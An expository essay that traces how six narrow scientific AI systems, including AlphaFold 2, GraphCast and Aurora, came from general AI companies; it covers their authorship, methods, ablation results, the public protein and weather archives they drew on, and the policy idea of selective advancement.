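# Why narrow scientific breakthroughs came from general-purpose AI laboratories

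## Six scientific AI systems and the companies that built them

A narrow scientific system is a machine-learning model trained for one scientific task, such as predicting the shape of a protein or tomorrow's weather. Six of the best known appeared between 2021 and 2024. They came from DeepMind (part of Google), NVIDIA, Huawei and Microsoft. All four are general AI developers, meaning companies whose main AI business is general models or the chips and cloud services behind them. One might have expected the systems to come from domain institutes, which are university groups, public agencies and research centres devoted to a single science.

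| System | Task | Developer | First publication | Authors with no post at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence | DeepMind | July 2021, journal article | 1 of 34 (Seoul National University) |
| FourCastNet | Global weather, up to a week ahead | NVIDIA | February 2022, preprint | 6 of 13 (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Michigan, Rice, Purdue); 2 more at both NVIDIA and Caltech |
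| Pangu-Weather | Global weather, from one hour to a week ahead | Huawei | November 2022, preprint | None of 6 |
| GraphCast | Global weather, up to ten days ahead | DeepMind, with Google Research | December 2022, preprint | None of 18 |
| GNoME | Finding new crystals that should be stable | DeepMind, with Google Research | November 2023, journal article | None of 6 |
| Aurora | Global weather, air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks | Microsoft | May 2024, preprint | 3 of 18 (Cambridge, National Taiwan University); 5 more at both Microsoft and a university |

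The six papers list 95 author names in total, and only ten belong to people without a post at the company concerned. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) and *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) have no authors from outside Huawei or Google. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the AlphaFold 2 paper, has one outside author, Martin Steinegger, who created one of the sequence databases that the system searches.

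The other two papers have more mixed authorship. *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) is close to a joint venture between a chip maker and public science, since its second and third authors both worked at Lawrence Berkeley, a US government laboratory. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024), the Aurora paper, lists five researchers who hold a university post as well as their Microsoft one, and its corresponding author gives a University of Pennsylvania address.

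Author lists show who built a model but omit the crystallographers, chemists and weather-centre staff whose data the networks learned from, so they understate what domain institutes contributed. Choosing six famous company products also makes the companies' dominance look more complete than it was. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is the public body whose forecasts are the usual standard of comparison. Its history of the field, *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, credits the first of the 2022 weather papers to Ryan Keisler, an individual with no affiliation, a week ahead of NVIDIA. Three of the six systems came from DeepMind, so anything peculiar to that laboratory counts three times in the table.

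### How a network learns, and what it costs

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into a prediction, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. GraphCast takes in the state of the whole atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts its state six hours from now. Each state consists of about 235 million values, and the network has 36.7 million parameters.

Training is the search for parameter values that make the predictions good. The parameters start out as random noise, as Bi and colleagues explain, so the first forecasts are worthless. The training program compares each forecast with the weather that actually followed and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. It then works backwards through the calculation to find, for every parameter θ, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each parameter a small step in the helpful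 direction:

new θ = old θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times; Bodnar and colleagues ran 150,000 steps in Aurora's first phase of training. Nobody writes the equations of atmospheric physics into the procedure. This is the main difference from numerical weather prediction, the established method, which forecasts by solving those equations on a grid. Researchers then test the finished network on data left out of training. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on data from 2018 onwards.

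The loss also determines what task a network learns. Training adjusted GraphCast's parameters only to improve its weather forecasts, so the model can only forecast weather.

Two designs recur among the six systems. The first is the transformer, a network that calculates how relevant each part of the input is to every other part, an operation known as attention. Researchers first used transformers for language and then for images, and from images it was a short step to weather maps. AlphaFold 2, FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and Aurora all use attention or a close relative of it. Attention can require a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of parts. Cutting the global grid of Pathak and colleagues into patches of eight points by eight, the size they give as an example, produces 16,200 patches and some 262 million pairs to compare in every layer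 of the network. FourCastNet therefore replaces the pairwise comparison with a mixing step based on Fourier transforms, which requires less computation because the work grows only a little faster than the number of patches.

A graph neural network works on points joined by lines. In each round, every point collects messages from the points it is joined to and updates its own description, so information spreads one link further. In GNoME, the points are atoms, joined when they lie within four ångströms (four ten-millionths of a millimetre) of one another. In GraphCast, they are 40,962 places spread evenly over the globe. Some of the links between these places are long, so a disturbance over the Pacific can affect the forecast for Europe within a few rounds.

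Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed actually achieved, times the seconds of training. Neither the number of chips nor the length of the run is a good measure of compute by itself. Pathak and colleagues trained the first FourCastNet in about 16 hours on 64 NVIDIA processors, or 1,024 processor-hours. In a follow-up paper, *FourCastNet*, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) reported a 67.4-minute training run on 3,072 processors of JUWELS Booster, a German public supercomputer. That run used more than three times the processor-hours in about a fourteenth of the time.

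Running a trained model is another matter, and a cheap one. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

### Four kinds of company

DeepMind is literally a general-purpose AI laboratory. Google DeepMind, formed when DeepMind merged with the Google Brain research group, presents its work on its website as leading "ultimately" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. DeepMind's early successes were in games, first Atari video games and then Go. Kohli (2026), who heads the science programme that grew inside the laboratory, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that it looks for "root node" problems, bottlenecks whose removal would open up much further research, and prefers those that scientists do not expect to solve by traditional means within a decade. Protein folding also had the features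 that suit machine learning: an enormous number of possible answers, a clear measure of success and decades of experimental data. This is an insider's account, written after a Nobel Prize, and criteria drawn up in hindsight will naturally fit the successes. Still, it makes clear that DeepMind went looking for scientific problems and chose them partly because they suited methods it already had.

Microsoft's case is different because Aurora came from a group within its corporate research arm that is devoted entirely to science. The group's director, Bishop, introduced it in *AI4Science to empower the fifth paradigm of scientific discovery* by predicting that deep learning would transform the natural sciences over the coming decade. Microsoft describes it as a global organisation working at the intersection of machine learning and the natural sciences, and lists climate change, green energy,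 sustainable materials and new drugs among its concerns. The group resembles a domain institute more than a laboratory pursuing general intelligence, except that Microsoft funds it and supplies its computers.

Huawei's cloud business, which rents out computing power, developed Pangu-Weather. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the Pangu-Weather paper, lists Huawei Cloud in Shenzhen as the only affiliation, with no weather service or university meteorology department. Bi and colleagues called computer vision the field most similar to weather forecasting, since both deal with large grids of numbers, and they approached forecasting in a similar way.

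NVIDIA designs chips, and it supplied the hardware for two of its competitors' models as well as its own. Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on 192 NVIDIA processors, and Microsoft trained Aurora on 32. DeepMind was the only one of the four companies to use other hardware, training AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast on Google's in-house chips.

The phrase "general-purpose laboratory" thus covers quite different organisations. Only DeepMind, among those that did the work, had general intelligence as its declared aim. But all four companies had extensive general resources (chips, software and people who knew how to train big networks) that they had built up for purposes other than protein chemistry or meteorology.

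### Narrow models from general organisations

All six models were specialized. None contains a chatbot, a language model or any of the other five. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures and sequences. GNoME's first version learned from about 69,000 materials in an open database. FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast learned from ERA5, ECMWF's consistent reconstruction of past global weather. When a network starts from random parameters, as Pangu-Weather did, those parameters carry over nothing that its maker's other models have learned.

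Aurora comes closest to being an exception. Bodnar and colleagues call it a foundation model, a large model that developers first train on a broad body of data and then adapt to particular jobs through a shorter second training, known as fine-tuning. They say they took the idea from successes in other fields, including OpenAI's language models. They borrowed only the method, and first trained Aurora on more than a million hours of data about the Earth, with no text. On every air pollution target, the adapted model beat the same network trained from scratch, by 54 per cent on average. Because that gain came from other Earth data, Aurora is evidence for the value of breadth within one science but offers little evidence about the value of general AI.

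Kohli's essay presents AlphaFold 2 and GNoME as products of a strategy of building bespoke tools. Each takes in one kind of data and answers one kind of question, so neither fits Kohli's argument that AI is "domain agnostic" and can combine insights from fields that no one person masters. That argument may be true of the methods, and of newer systems that can read the literature of many disciplines.

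The narrow models and general AI were linked by the organisation that built them. One small sign of this is that Alexander Pritzel and Oriol Vinyals co-wrote both the AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast papers, though the sciences of proteins and weather have almost nothing in common and the two systems shared no trained model.

### Selective advancement

Selective advancement means speeding up some AI capabilities while slowing or withholding others. A government might pay for better protein and weather models while restricting the training of ever larger general ones. The proposal depends on the two being separable. Finished models clearly are, since GraphCast would still forecast the weather if Google deleted every language model it owns.

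All six systems came from general AI developers, but this does not show that only such developers could have built them. Domain institutes might have built them later, and for policy the length of that delay may matter more than who built them first. It is also unclear whether the next such system will depend on general AI developers, and therefore whether anyone can advance narrow scientific AI without also advancing general AI.

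The answer also depends on why the companies came first, and the possible causes support different answers. One is public data. All six systems started from scientific archives, most of them open to anyone. That helps explain how outsiders could enter a field, but it cannot explain why they overtook the insiders, since ECMWF had ERA5 before NVIDIA or Huawei did.

Another possible explanation is that narrow systems borrow their methods from general AI research. According to *ArchesWeatherGen*, a 2026 paper on a later weather model, the designs of such models typically come from computer vision, with additions to suit a spherical atmosphere. If borrowed methods were decisive, narrow science depends on general AI research, but only on its published results, which a university can read as easily as a company. A long slowdown in general AI might still cut off the supply of new methods.

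Dependence on others for computing power would be simpler to address, because a state can buy chips for a weather centre more easily than it can assemble a team. Kohli's recipe requires specialists from several disciplines who stay on one problem until they solve it. A university that relies on short grants and doctoral theses may struggle to keep such a group together, even when it has the data and the computers.

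ECMWF attributes the rise of machine learning to better hardware, more data, free software libraries and accumulated experience in designing networks. It leaves out organisation and money, which is reasonable because it is explaining a change that reached every field, not the companies' head start in weather forecasting. Money may still be the strongest link between general AI and the narrow work. If the companies paid for protein and weather models out of what they earned, or hoped to earn, from general AI, then holding back general AI would also remove the funding for those models, unless someone else were willing to pay.

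## AlphaFold 2: public protein data and borrowed methods

AlphaFold 2 is a good case for testing whether public data and borrowed methods helped cause the companies' lead. DeepMind relied heavily on both, and outside researchers have since studied the system part by part.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but working out the shape by experiment, usually with X-rays or an electron microscope, takes months or years for a single protein. Calculating the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for more than 50 years when Jumper and colleagues published AlphaFold 2.

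### The archive and the evolutionary record

Experimenters deposit the structures they solve in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), an archive that anyone may download. It held about 140,000 structures in 2018 and holds 240,000 now, many of them near-duplicates (Outeiral, 2026, *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*). DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the structures released by the end of April 2018. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) attributes the data behind the system, which DeepMind could use for free, to decades of effort and "many billions of dollars in public investment".

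For a long time, the only dependable way to predict a protein's structure also relied on the PDB. If someone had already solved the structure of a related protein, researchers could use it as a template and adjust the details. Without a template, they searched for the shape with the lowest energy. They rarely found it except for small proteins, because the energy formulas were crude and the number of possible shapes was enormous.

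A better route came from another kind of public data, the sequences of proteins whose shapes are unknown. When two amino acids far apart on the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Researchers can find such pairs with a multiple sequence alignment, which lists the sequences of related proteins one to a row. Positions that change together show up as correlated columns, which suggest that they touch. Even a few reliable contacts between distant parts of the chain rule out most possible shapes.

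Researchers proposed the idea in 1994, and for years it hardly worked. In Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers of the field's main contest record that accuracy on the most confidently predicted long-range contacts stuck at around 20 per cent from 2000 to 2014. The trouble was indirect correlation. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will be correlated even if they never meet. From about 2010 several academic groups, among them those of Debora Marks and Chris Sander and of David Jones, made headway with statistical models that considered all pairs of positions at once. In direct coupling analysis, for instance, the probability of a sequence a₁ … a_L is

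P(a₁, …, a_L) ∝ exp( Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) )

Here hᵢ describes which amino acids position i favours, and Jᵢⱼ describes how strongly the amino acid at i depends on the one at j. Because the method fits all the couplings together, strong A–B and B–C couplings can explain a correlation between A and C while the A–C coupling stays near zero. A large Jᵢⱼ therefore suggests a real contact between i and j.

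The long plateau counts against any explanation that rests on public data alone, because contact prediction stalled even as sequences accumulated in huge numbers. Outeiral mentions that some researchers credit most of the later gains to growing databases, so the data mattered, but they were of little use until researchers had the right statistical methods.

In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group, also at a university, passed the couplings through a deep convolutional network, a design from image recognition. The network processed the grid of couplings much like a picture, so evidence from the whole grid could correct the prediction of any one contact. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who was working on the same problem, calls Xu's paper the nearest the field came to an "ImageNet moment", a reference to the image-recognition contest that deep learning won in 2012.

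These methods still worked in two stages. A network predicted contacts, and a separate program then built a shape to match, so errors in the final shape could not be used to correct the network. AlQuraishi's own recurrent geometric network went from sequence to three-dimensional coordinates in a single trainable calculation, an approach called end-to-end. John Ingraham, with Marks, Sander and another colleague, did the same with NEMO, which simulated folding and trained through several hundred steps of the simulation. Neither model used a full alignment, and neither could compete with the co-evolution methods. So by the end of 2018 the academic literature contained most of the main ideas, but in separate systems.

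### CASP and the first AlphaFold

The contest is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since 1994. Its founders wanted to stop researchers from "predicting" structures that they already knew. Experimental laboratories hand over sequences whose structures are still unpublished, teams usually have three weeks to submit models, and independent assessors score the entries without knowing who made them. The main score, GDT_TS, is

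GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within one ångström of its true position once the two structures have been laid over each other, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the same for two, four and eight ångströms. A score of about 20 is no better than chance, and 50 means that the overall fold is right. Above 90, the CASP organisers consider a model competitive with experiment.

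DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13. The first AlphaFold used a convolutional network on co-evolution data, much as Xu had, but predicted probabilities for a range of distances between every pair of amino acids. It converted these probabilities into an energy surface specific to the protein and moved downhill on it to find the shape. Xu had independently switched from contacts to distances, but kept only the most likely distance for each pair and discarded the rest.

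AlphaFold won CASP13 in 2018. *Before and after AlphaFold2*, a review of the field, gives it a summed z-score of 52.8 in the hardest category, proteins with no usable template, against 36.6 for the runner-up. The z-score measures how far a team's entries stood above the average. Typical best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to above 60 GDT_TS, although other groups' deep networks contributed to that rise, and AlphaFold had the best model for only about a third of the targets. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, guessed that half of its improvement came from simple ideas and half from excellent engineering of the network. The CASP organisers wrote that DeepMind had built its 2018 methods directly on the CASP community's ideas.

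### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 was almost entirely new. John Jumper, who led the work and shared a Nobel Prize for it, described its development in a lecture, Jumper (2024), *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*. The team first set evolutionary data aside, partly to force itself to abandon its highly tuned old system and to learn how to build physics into a network. An early hybrid fed the old system's distance predictions into a new module that produced coordinates directly. It scored about two GDT points worse than the first AlphaFold, close enough to suggest that end-to-end prediction would work. The team then started again on the half of the system that used evolutionary data.

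AlphaFold 2 first uses standard search programs to find relatives of the target protein in public databases and align them. These programs also fetch a few known structures of similar proteins, if there are any. The network then maintains two tables. The alignment table has a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the target. The pair table has an entry for every pair of positions, describing how the two are related in space. Earlier methods reduced the alignment to pairwise statistics before passing it to the network, whereas AlphaFold 2 retains the alignment and keeps revising it.

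A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, refines both tables. In each block, attention along the rows relates the positions within one sequence, and attention down the columns compares different sequences at one position. Small networks called transition layers then update each entry. To pass information to the pair table, the block multiplies the descriptions of columns i and j, sequence by sequence, and adds up the products. The result closely resembles the correlations that the co-evolution researchers calculated, except that training determines the descriptions. The pair table in turn influences which positions the row attention compares.

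The pair table also has to be consistent with itself. If A is near B and B is near C, A cannot be far from C. Each block therefore revises the entry for positions i and j by way of every third position k:

new zᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ + f( Σₖ aᵢₖ × bⱼₖ )

where z is an entry in the pair table, a and b are learned transformations of other entries, and f is a further learned step. Jumper and colleagues call this the triangle multiplicative update, and they add a form of attention that works around triangles in a similar way. Neither operation enforces the geometry. As AlQuraishi (2021), in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, points out, the design only makes it easy for the network to learn that the sides of a triangle constrain one another.

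Next comes the structure module, which turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid body floating free of its neighbours, and all of them start at the same point. Over eight rounds it moves and rotates them into place. Breaking the chain in this way seems perverse, but it allows every part of the protein to move at once without dragging the rest along. A special operation, invariant point attention, decides how strongly amino acid i takes account of amino acid j. In simplified form the score is

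score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ / √c + bᵢⱼ − γ Σₚ | Tᵢuᵢₚ − Tⱼvⱼₚ |²

The first term is ordinary attention, in which q and k are lists of c numbers that the network calculates for each amino acid. The second comes from the pair table. For the third, the network places several points (u and v) around each amino acid, and T converts them to common coordinates. The score falls as the points get farther apart, at a rate γ set during training. Because the third term depends only on distances, rotating the whole protein doesn't change it.

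AlphaFold 2 then feeds the results back through the whole network, usually three more times, which is called recycling. Jumper and colleagues trained extra modules to predict the structure after every block, and found that the predictions for some proteins settled within the first few layers. The predicted structure of ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, kept changing almost to the end.

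Finally, the network estimates its own accuracy at every position, on a scale from 0 to 100. These estimates are good enough to help choose between predictions. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that ranking five predictions for each target by confidence raised the average score by 0.69 GDT points. Choosing the best prediction every time would have raised it by 0.80.

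The team also borrowed training methods. Besides learning from PDB structures, the network had to fill in hidden parts of the alignment, an exercise taken from the language model BERT. The team then used an early version of the network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences with no known structure, and trained the final version by drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and the rest from the PDB.

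| Part of AlphaFold 2 | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Attention | Language models, later image recognition |
| Separate attention along rows and columns | Image recognition |
| Filling in hidden parts of the alignment | Language models (BERT) |
| Training on the network's own predictions | Image recognition |
| Recycling | Related techniques in image analysis |
| Co-evolution as evidence of contact; sequence search tools | Academic protein research |
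| End-to-end prediction of coordinates | General deep learning; first applied to proteins by AlQuraishi and by Ingraham's group |
| Triangle updates | Designed by DeepMind for proteins |
| Invariant point attention | Designed by DeepMind for proteins, probably inspired by an earlier protein model of Ingraham's |

Everything in the table that came from general AI had already been published. Yet the group that independently built a similar model at about the same time, by applying attention and BERT's training exercise to alignments, was at Facebook. Tencent, another technology company, ran the best automatic server on one of the CASP14 targets that Lupas and colleagues examined, and eleven other groups submitted that server's prediction, sometimes slightly altered, as their own best. These are only two cases, but they suggest that familiarity with general AI methods mattered more than access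 to them.

### Which parts mattered

In his lecture, Jumper asked "Which parts mattered?" and answered "All of it". Ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one part and measure how much performance drops, give a more detailed answer.

The team first varied the data. Leaving out BFD, a database of some 2.2 billion sequences built for the project, lowered accuracy on the CASP14 proteins by 0.4 GDT points. Leaving out MGnify, a public collection of sequences from environmental samples, lowered it by 0.7. Leaving out both lowered it by 6.1, mostly because a few proteins lost more than 20 points each. The two databases overlap, and a protein only needs enough related sequences from either one. Accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 aligned sequences and improves little beyond 100.

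AlQuraishi had expected less of the network's elaborate three-dimensional attention than others did, but was still shocked at how little it contributed. Removing it barely affected accuracy as long as recycling remained. Removing both lowered accuracy substantially, so each seems able to compensate for much of the loss of the other. AlQuraishi thought that removing recycling alone mattered just as little, but a reader of the post saw a large drop in the same chart. The two triangle operations are similarly redundant, in that Jumper and colleagues got accurate structures with either one and slightly better ones with both. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2026) removes triangle attention from a later family of models to save computing time.

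In *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, Hayes and Krishnan (2025) bypassed individual operations in a trained copy of OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, and measured its accuracy on 154 proteins. Accuracy fell most when they bypassed the transition layers or, among the types of attention, column attention. When column attention was the only attention left, the median loss in accuracy was 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bypassing triangle attention had little effect on most proteins, but bypassing both triangle operations led to poor predictions. Without the transition layers, the median loss was about 0.8, and the network effectively stopped working. This result may overstate how necessary those layers are, because the parts of a trained network have adapted to one another, and a network trained without the layers might have learned to compensate.

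Column attention and transition layers are standard transformer components. On this evidence, the borrowed parts contributed much of the network's performance, and no single invention for proteins was indispensable, though the network needed some way of handling geometry. But because an ablation starts from a finished design, it cannot measure how hard it was to find one in which all the parts worked together.

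### The result at CASP14

CASP14, held in 2020, drew 97 research groups from 19 countries. AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4. Its summed z-score was 244.0, compared with 90.8 for the next group. Jumper and colleagues report a median error in backbone position of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlQuraishi counted AlphaFold 2 as the best on 88 of 97 targets. In their later overview, the organisers report that another group scored higher on only four. AlQuraishi also mentions that DeepMind made 93 predictions, so four of his nine exceptions were probably targets it did not attempt, in which case the two counts would differ by only one.

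The scores were so high that one assessor said the team, still anonymous, had either nearly solved the problem or cheated somehow. Lupas and colleagues checked using a membrane protein whose structure was still unsolved, so the team could not have copied the answer. They had held X-ray data on the protein for almost ten years but could not interpret it without a good starting model. With AlphaFold 2's prediction, they solved the structure readily.

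DeepMind entered as a "human" team, and its researchers intervened on a few difficult targets. The interventions on three of them raised the average score by 1.14 points compared with the automatic system of the time. By the end of the contest, the team had improved that system enough to do almost as well without intervention.

### What remained unsolved

The CASP organisers declared the problem solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins", a qualification that leaves out a lot. Many proteins change shape as they work. LmrP, which pumps substances out of bacteria, opens alternately towards the inside and the outside of the cell, yet AlphaFold 2's first five predictions for it were nearly identical. The researchers obtained the other form only by using fewer sequences in the alignment and guiding the network with selected templates. The experimental structure matched one of these guided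 predictions, which was ranked third in their submission.

The system also does not explain how a protein folds. The successive structures inside the network are stages in a calculation, not steps in the physical folding process. AlQuraishi regards that process as an open scientific question and most of the other gaps, including complexes of several proteins, as engineering problems. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted only single chains, and it did badly on part of a bacterial flagellum whose shape depends on its neighbours. Progress in the contest's separate category for complexes was small.

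Opinions differ on how much physics the network learned. Outeiral thinks it learned mainly "protein genealogy", and that reliance on co-evolution still limits its successors. The drop in accuracy for proteins with few known relatives supports this view. The system's success with proteins designed from scratch, which have no evolutionary history, counts against it. Outeiral responds that designers choose unusually simple, well-behaved folds, for which the search is easy.

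### Public science and DeepMind's share

Credit for AlphaFold 2 cannot be divided into percentages, because the contributions are not additive. Without the PDB, DeepMind would have had nothing to train on, however skilled it was. The more useful comparison is with the other groups at CASP14, which could download the same structures and sequences and read the same papers on attention. The gap between a median error of 2.8 ångströms and AlphaFold 2's 0.96 is therefore a fair measure of what DeepMind had added by 2020. If anything, it understates that contribution, because AlQuraishi credits much of the other groups' progress since 2018 to the first AlphaFold.

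DeepMind stood out for its skill in adapting and combining the borrowed methods. The CASP organisers attribute this to unmatched expertise in deep learning and a team larger than a typical academic group. They add that the other participants together probably had more people and computers, but these were split among competing groups.

In 2018 AlQuraishi expected predictions as good as AlphaFold 2's only towards the end of the 2020s. After CASP14, AlQuraishi first guessed that academic groups would have needed ten years to match DeepMind on their own, while a friend guessed two. After reading the full method, AlQuraishi settled on at least five or six. This is one expert's guess about something that never happened. The speed with which universities copied AlphaFold 2 can't test it, because by then they knew that the problem could be solved and roughly how.

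## Weather models trained on a public archive

Many separate laboratories contributed to the public archive of protein structures, but a single public body, ECMWF, built the weather archive. It also ran the forecasts that others used as a benchmark and published the first attempt to replace such forecasts with a neural network, but companies overtook ECMWF within five years.

### Numerical weather prediction and ERA5

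At the start of the twentieth century, meteorologists proposed numerical weather prediction, which forecasts the weather from the equations of physics. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson calculated a forecast by hand. Pathak and colleagues write that it took him six weeks to calculate six hours of weather.

A modern computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes, works out how the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation from the new values. ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) has boxes about nine kilometres wide in 137 layers. It moves forward nine minutes at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,600 steps. Many processes inside clouds are too small for the boxes to capture, so modellers approximate them with simpler formulas, which introduce errors.

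The calculation also needs a starting point, and no set of instruments measures the whole atmosphere at once. Forecasters fill the gaps by data assimilation, which takes a short forecast from the previous run as a first guess and corrects it with the latest observations. For one quantity measured in one place, the simplest version is

analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

where K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the observation is more reliable than the forecast. The corrected state of the whole atmosphere is called the analysis. It is never perfect, and small errors in it grow, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points.

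A reanalysis does the same for the past. ECMWF upgrades the model behind its everyday analyses about once or twice a year, so those analyses aren't consistent over time. For ERA5, ECMWF ran decades of old observations through the 2016 version of IFS. The result gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940, at 37 levels, on a grid with points a quarter of a degree (about 28 kilometres) apart. Anyone can download it for free from the European Union's Copernicus service. Most developers start their training data in 1979, because satellites made very few observations before then.

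ERA5 suits machine learning well because it has no gaps and its regular grid resembles a stack of images. It also needs no manual labeling, because a model can learn, for example, to predict the weather at six in the evening from the weather at noon. Pathak and colleagues obtained 54,020 such training examples from 37 years of data.

But ERA5 is partly the output of a physical model, and the networks learned that model's biases along with the weather. ERA5's rainfall often differs from rain gauge records, which is why Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their main tests. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *WeatherBench 2* that the networks' scores also zigzag every six hours, because ECMWF assimilates the observations for ERA5 in 12-hour blocks. Within a block, a network only has to imitate IFS, but from one block to the next it must also predict the correction that new observations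 will bring, which is harder.

### The models of 2018 to 2024

ECMWF used a neural network to speed up one part of its model, the radiation calculation, as early as the 1990s. In 2018 two of its scientists, Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer, trained a network on reanalysis data to replace the whole forecast model. ECMWF describes their paper as the first to do this for forecasts several days ahead. The network was simple and predicted only a few variables.

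Jonathan Weyn and Stephan Rasp, then both university researchers, took up the idea. Weyn and two colleagues projected the globe onto the six faces of a cube so that a network designed for flat images could process it. Rasp and Nils Thuerey trained a deeper network, first on climate simulations and then on ERA5, to predict the weather several days ahead in a single step. Their grid covered the whole Earth with only 32 by 64 points.

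In 2020 Rasp, Dueben, Weyn and others published WeatherBench, a standard test for such models. It supplied ERA5 data in a convenient form, forecasts to compare against and fixed measures of accuracy. The main measure is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √( average of w × (forecast − truth)² )

The average covers all places and dates, and the weight w corrects for grid cells shrinking towards the poles. A common test variable is Z500, which describes the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, with about half the atmosphere's mass below it. It shows the large-scale pattern of highs and lows.

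None of the early networks came close to the physical models, and weather centres treated the networks as experiments. Bi and colleagues quote an earlier prediction that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" would be needed before AI could outperform the physical models.

The gap narrowed abruptly in February 2022. *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) presented a network that one person had designed and trained using about $370 of rented computing. The network tracked at least 50 times as much information about the atmosphere as Weyn's or Rasp's models. In tests on 2020 weather, it was generally more accurate than the US Global Forecast System and slightly less accurate than IFS.

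Keisler had run many small experiments but no systematic ablations, and could offer only informed guesses about why the model did so well. The fuller description of the atmosphere probably helped, as did a chip with more memory than earlier researchers had used. One of the most important choices was to divide the error in each variable by the amount that variable typically changes in three hours, which worked much better than dividing by its overall spread.

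Keisler's design drew heavily on a graph network for simulating physical systems such as fluids, which Tobias Pfaff, Meire Fortunato, Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and Peter Battaglia had published in 2021. The last three later co-wrote the GraphCast paper, in which they built on Keisler's model and thanked Keisler for advice. The method thus passed from future members of the GraphCast team to an independent researcher and back, largely through published papers.

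FourCastNet followed a week after Keisler's paper and was the first such model to use ERA5's full resolution. Pangu-Weather came out in November. For five-day forecasts of Z500, Bi and colleagues report an error of 296.7 for Pangu-Weather, 333.7 for IFS and 462.5 for a 100-member FourCastNet ensemble. Within nine months, networks at this resolution had gone from well behind the best physical model to ahead of it, at least in the developers' own tests.

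| Date | Model | Grid spacing | Values forecast at each grid point | Result reported by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Weyn and colleagues (university) | About 1.9° (210 km) | 4 | Well behind physical models |
| 2021 | Rasp and Thuerey (university) | 5.6° (630 km) | 1 per network | Well behind physical models |
| February 2022 | Keisler (individual) | 1° (110 km) | 78 | Ahead of the US model, slightly behind IFS |
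| February 2022 | FourCastNet (NVIDIA and partners) | 0.25° (28 km) | 20, plus rainfall | Comparable to IFS for up to three days, then behind |
| November 2022 | Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | 0.25° (28 km) | 69 | Ahead of IFS on every variable compared |
| December 2022 | GraphCast (DeepMind) | 0.25° (28 km) | 227 | Ahead of IFS on 90 per cent of targets |
| May 2024 | Aurora (Microsoft) | 0.1° (11 km) in its finest version | Depends on the task | Ahead of IFS on 92 per cent of targets |

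Lam and colleagues report that GraphCast beat IFS on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 targets, each a combination of variable, height and lead time. ECMWF's history gives a figure of over 99 per cent, which probably refers to a narrower comparison in Lam and colleagues' paper. When the two highest levels of the atmosphere were left out, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7 per cent of the remaining targets.

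By the time Aurora appeared, the university pioneers had moved to the companies. Weyn was at Microsoft and co-authored Aurora. Rasp was at Google and led WeatherBench 2, the successor to the original test, with three co-authors from ECMWF.

This sequence separates the possible causes better than the history of AlphaFold 2 does. Public institutions had the archive, the basic idea and the standard test before any large company took part, and Keisler's result suggests that a first big advance didn't require a company. In 2022, the companies added full resolution and the remaining accuracy needed to outperform IFS.

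### One forecast step in GraphCast

GraphCast starts from two snapshots of the atmosphere, each with 227 values at each of 1,038,240 grid points. These points crowd together near the poles because lines of longitude converge there, and GraphCast does most of its computation on a more evenly spaced mesh.

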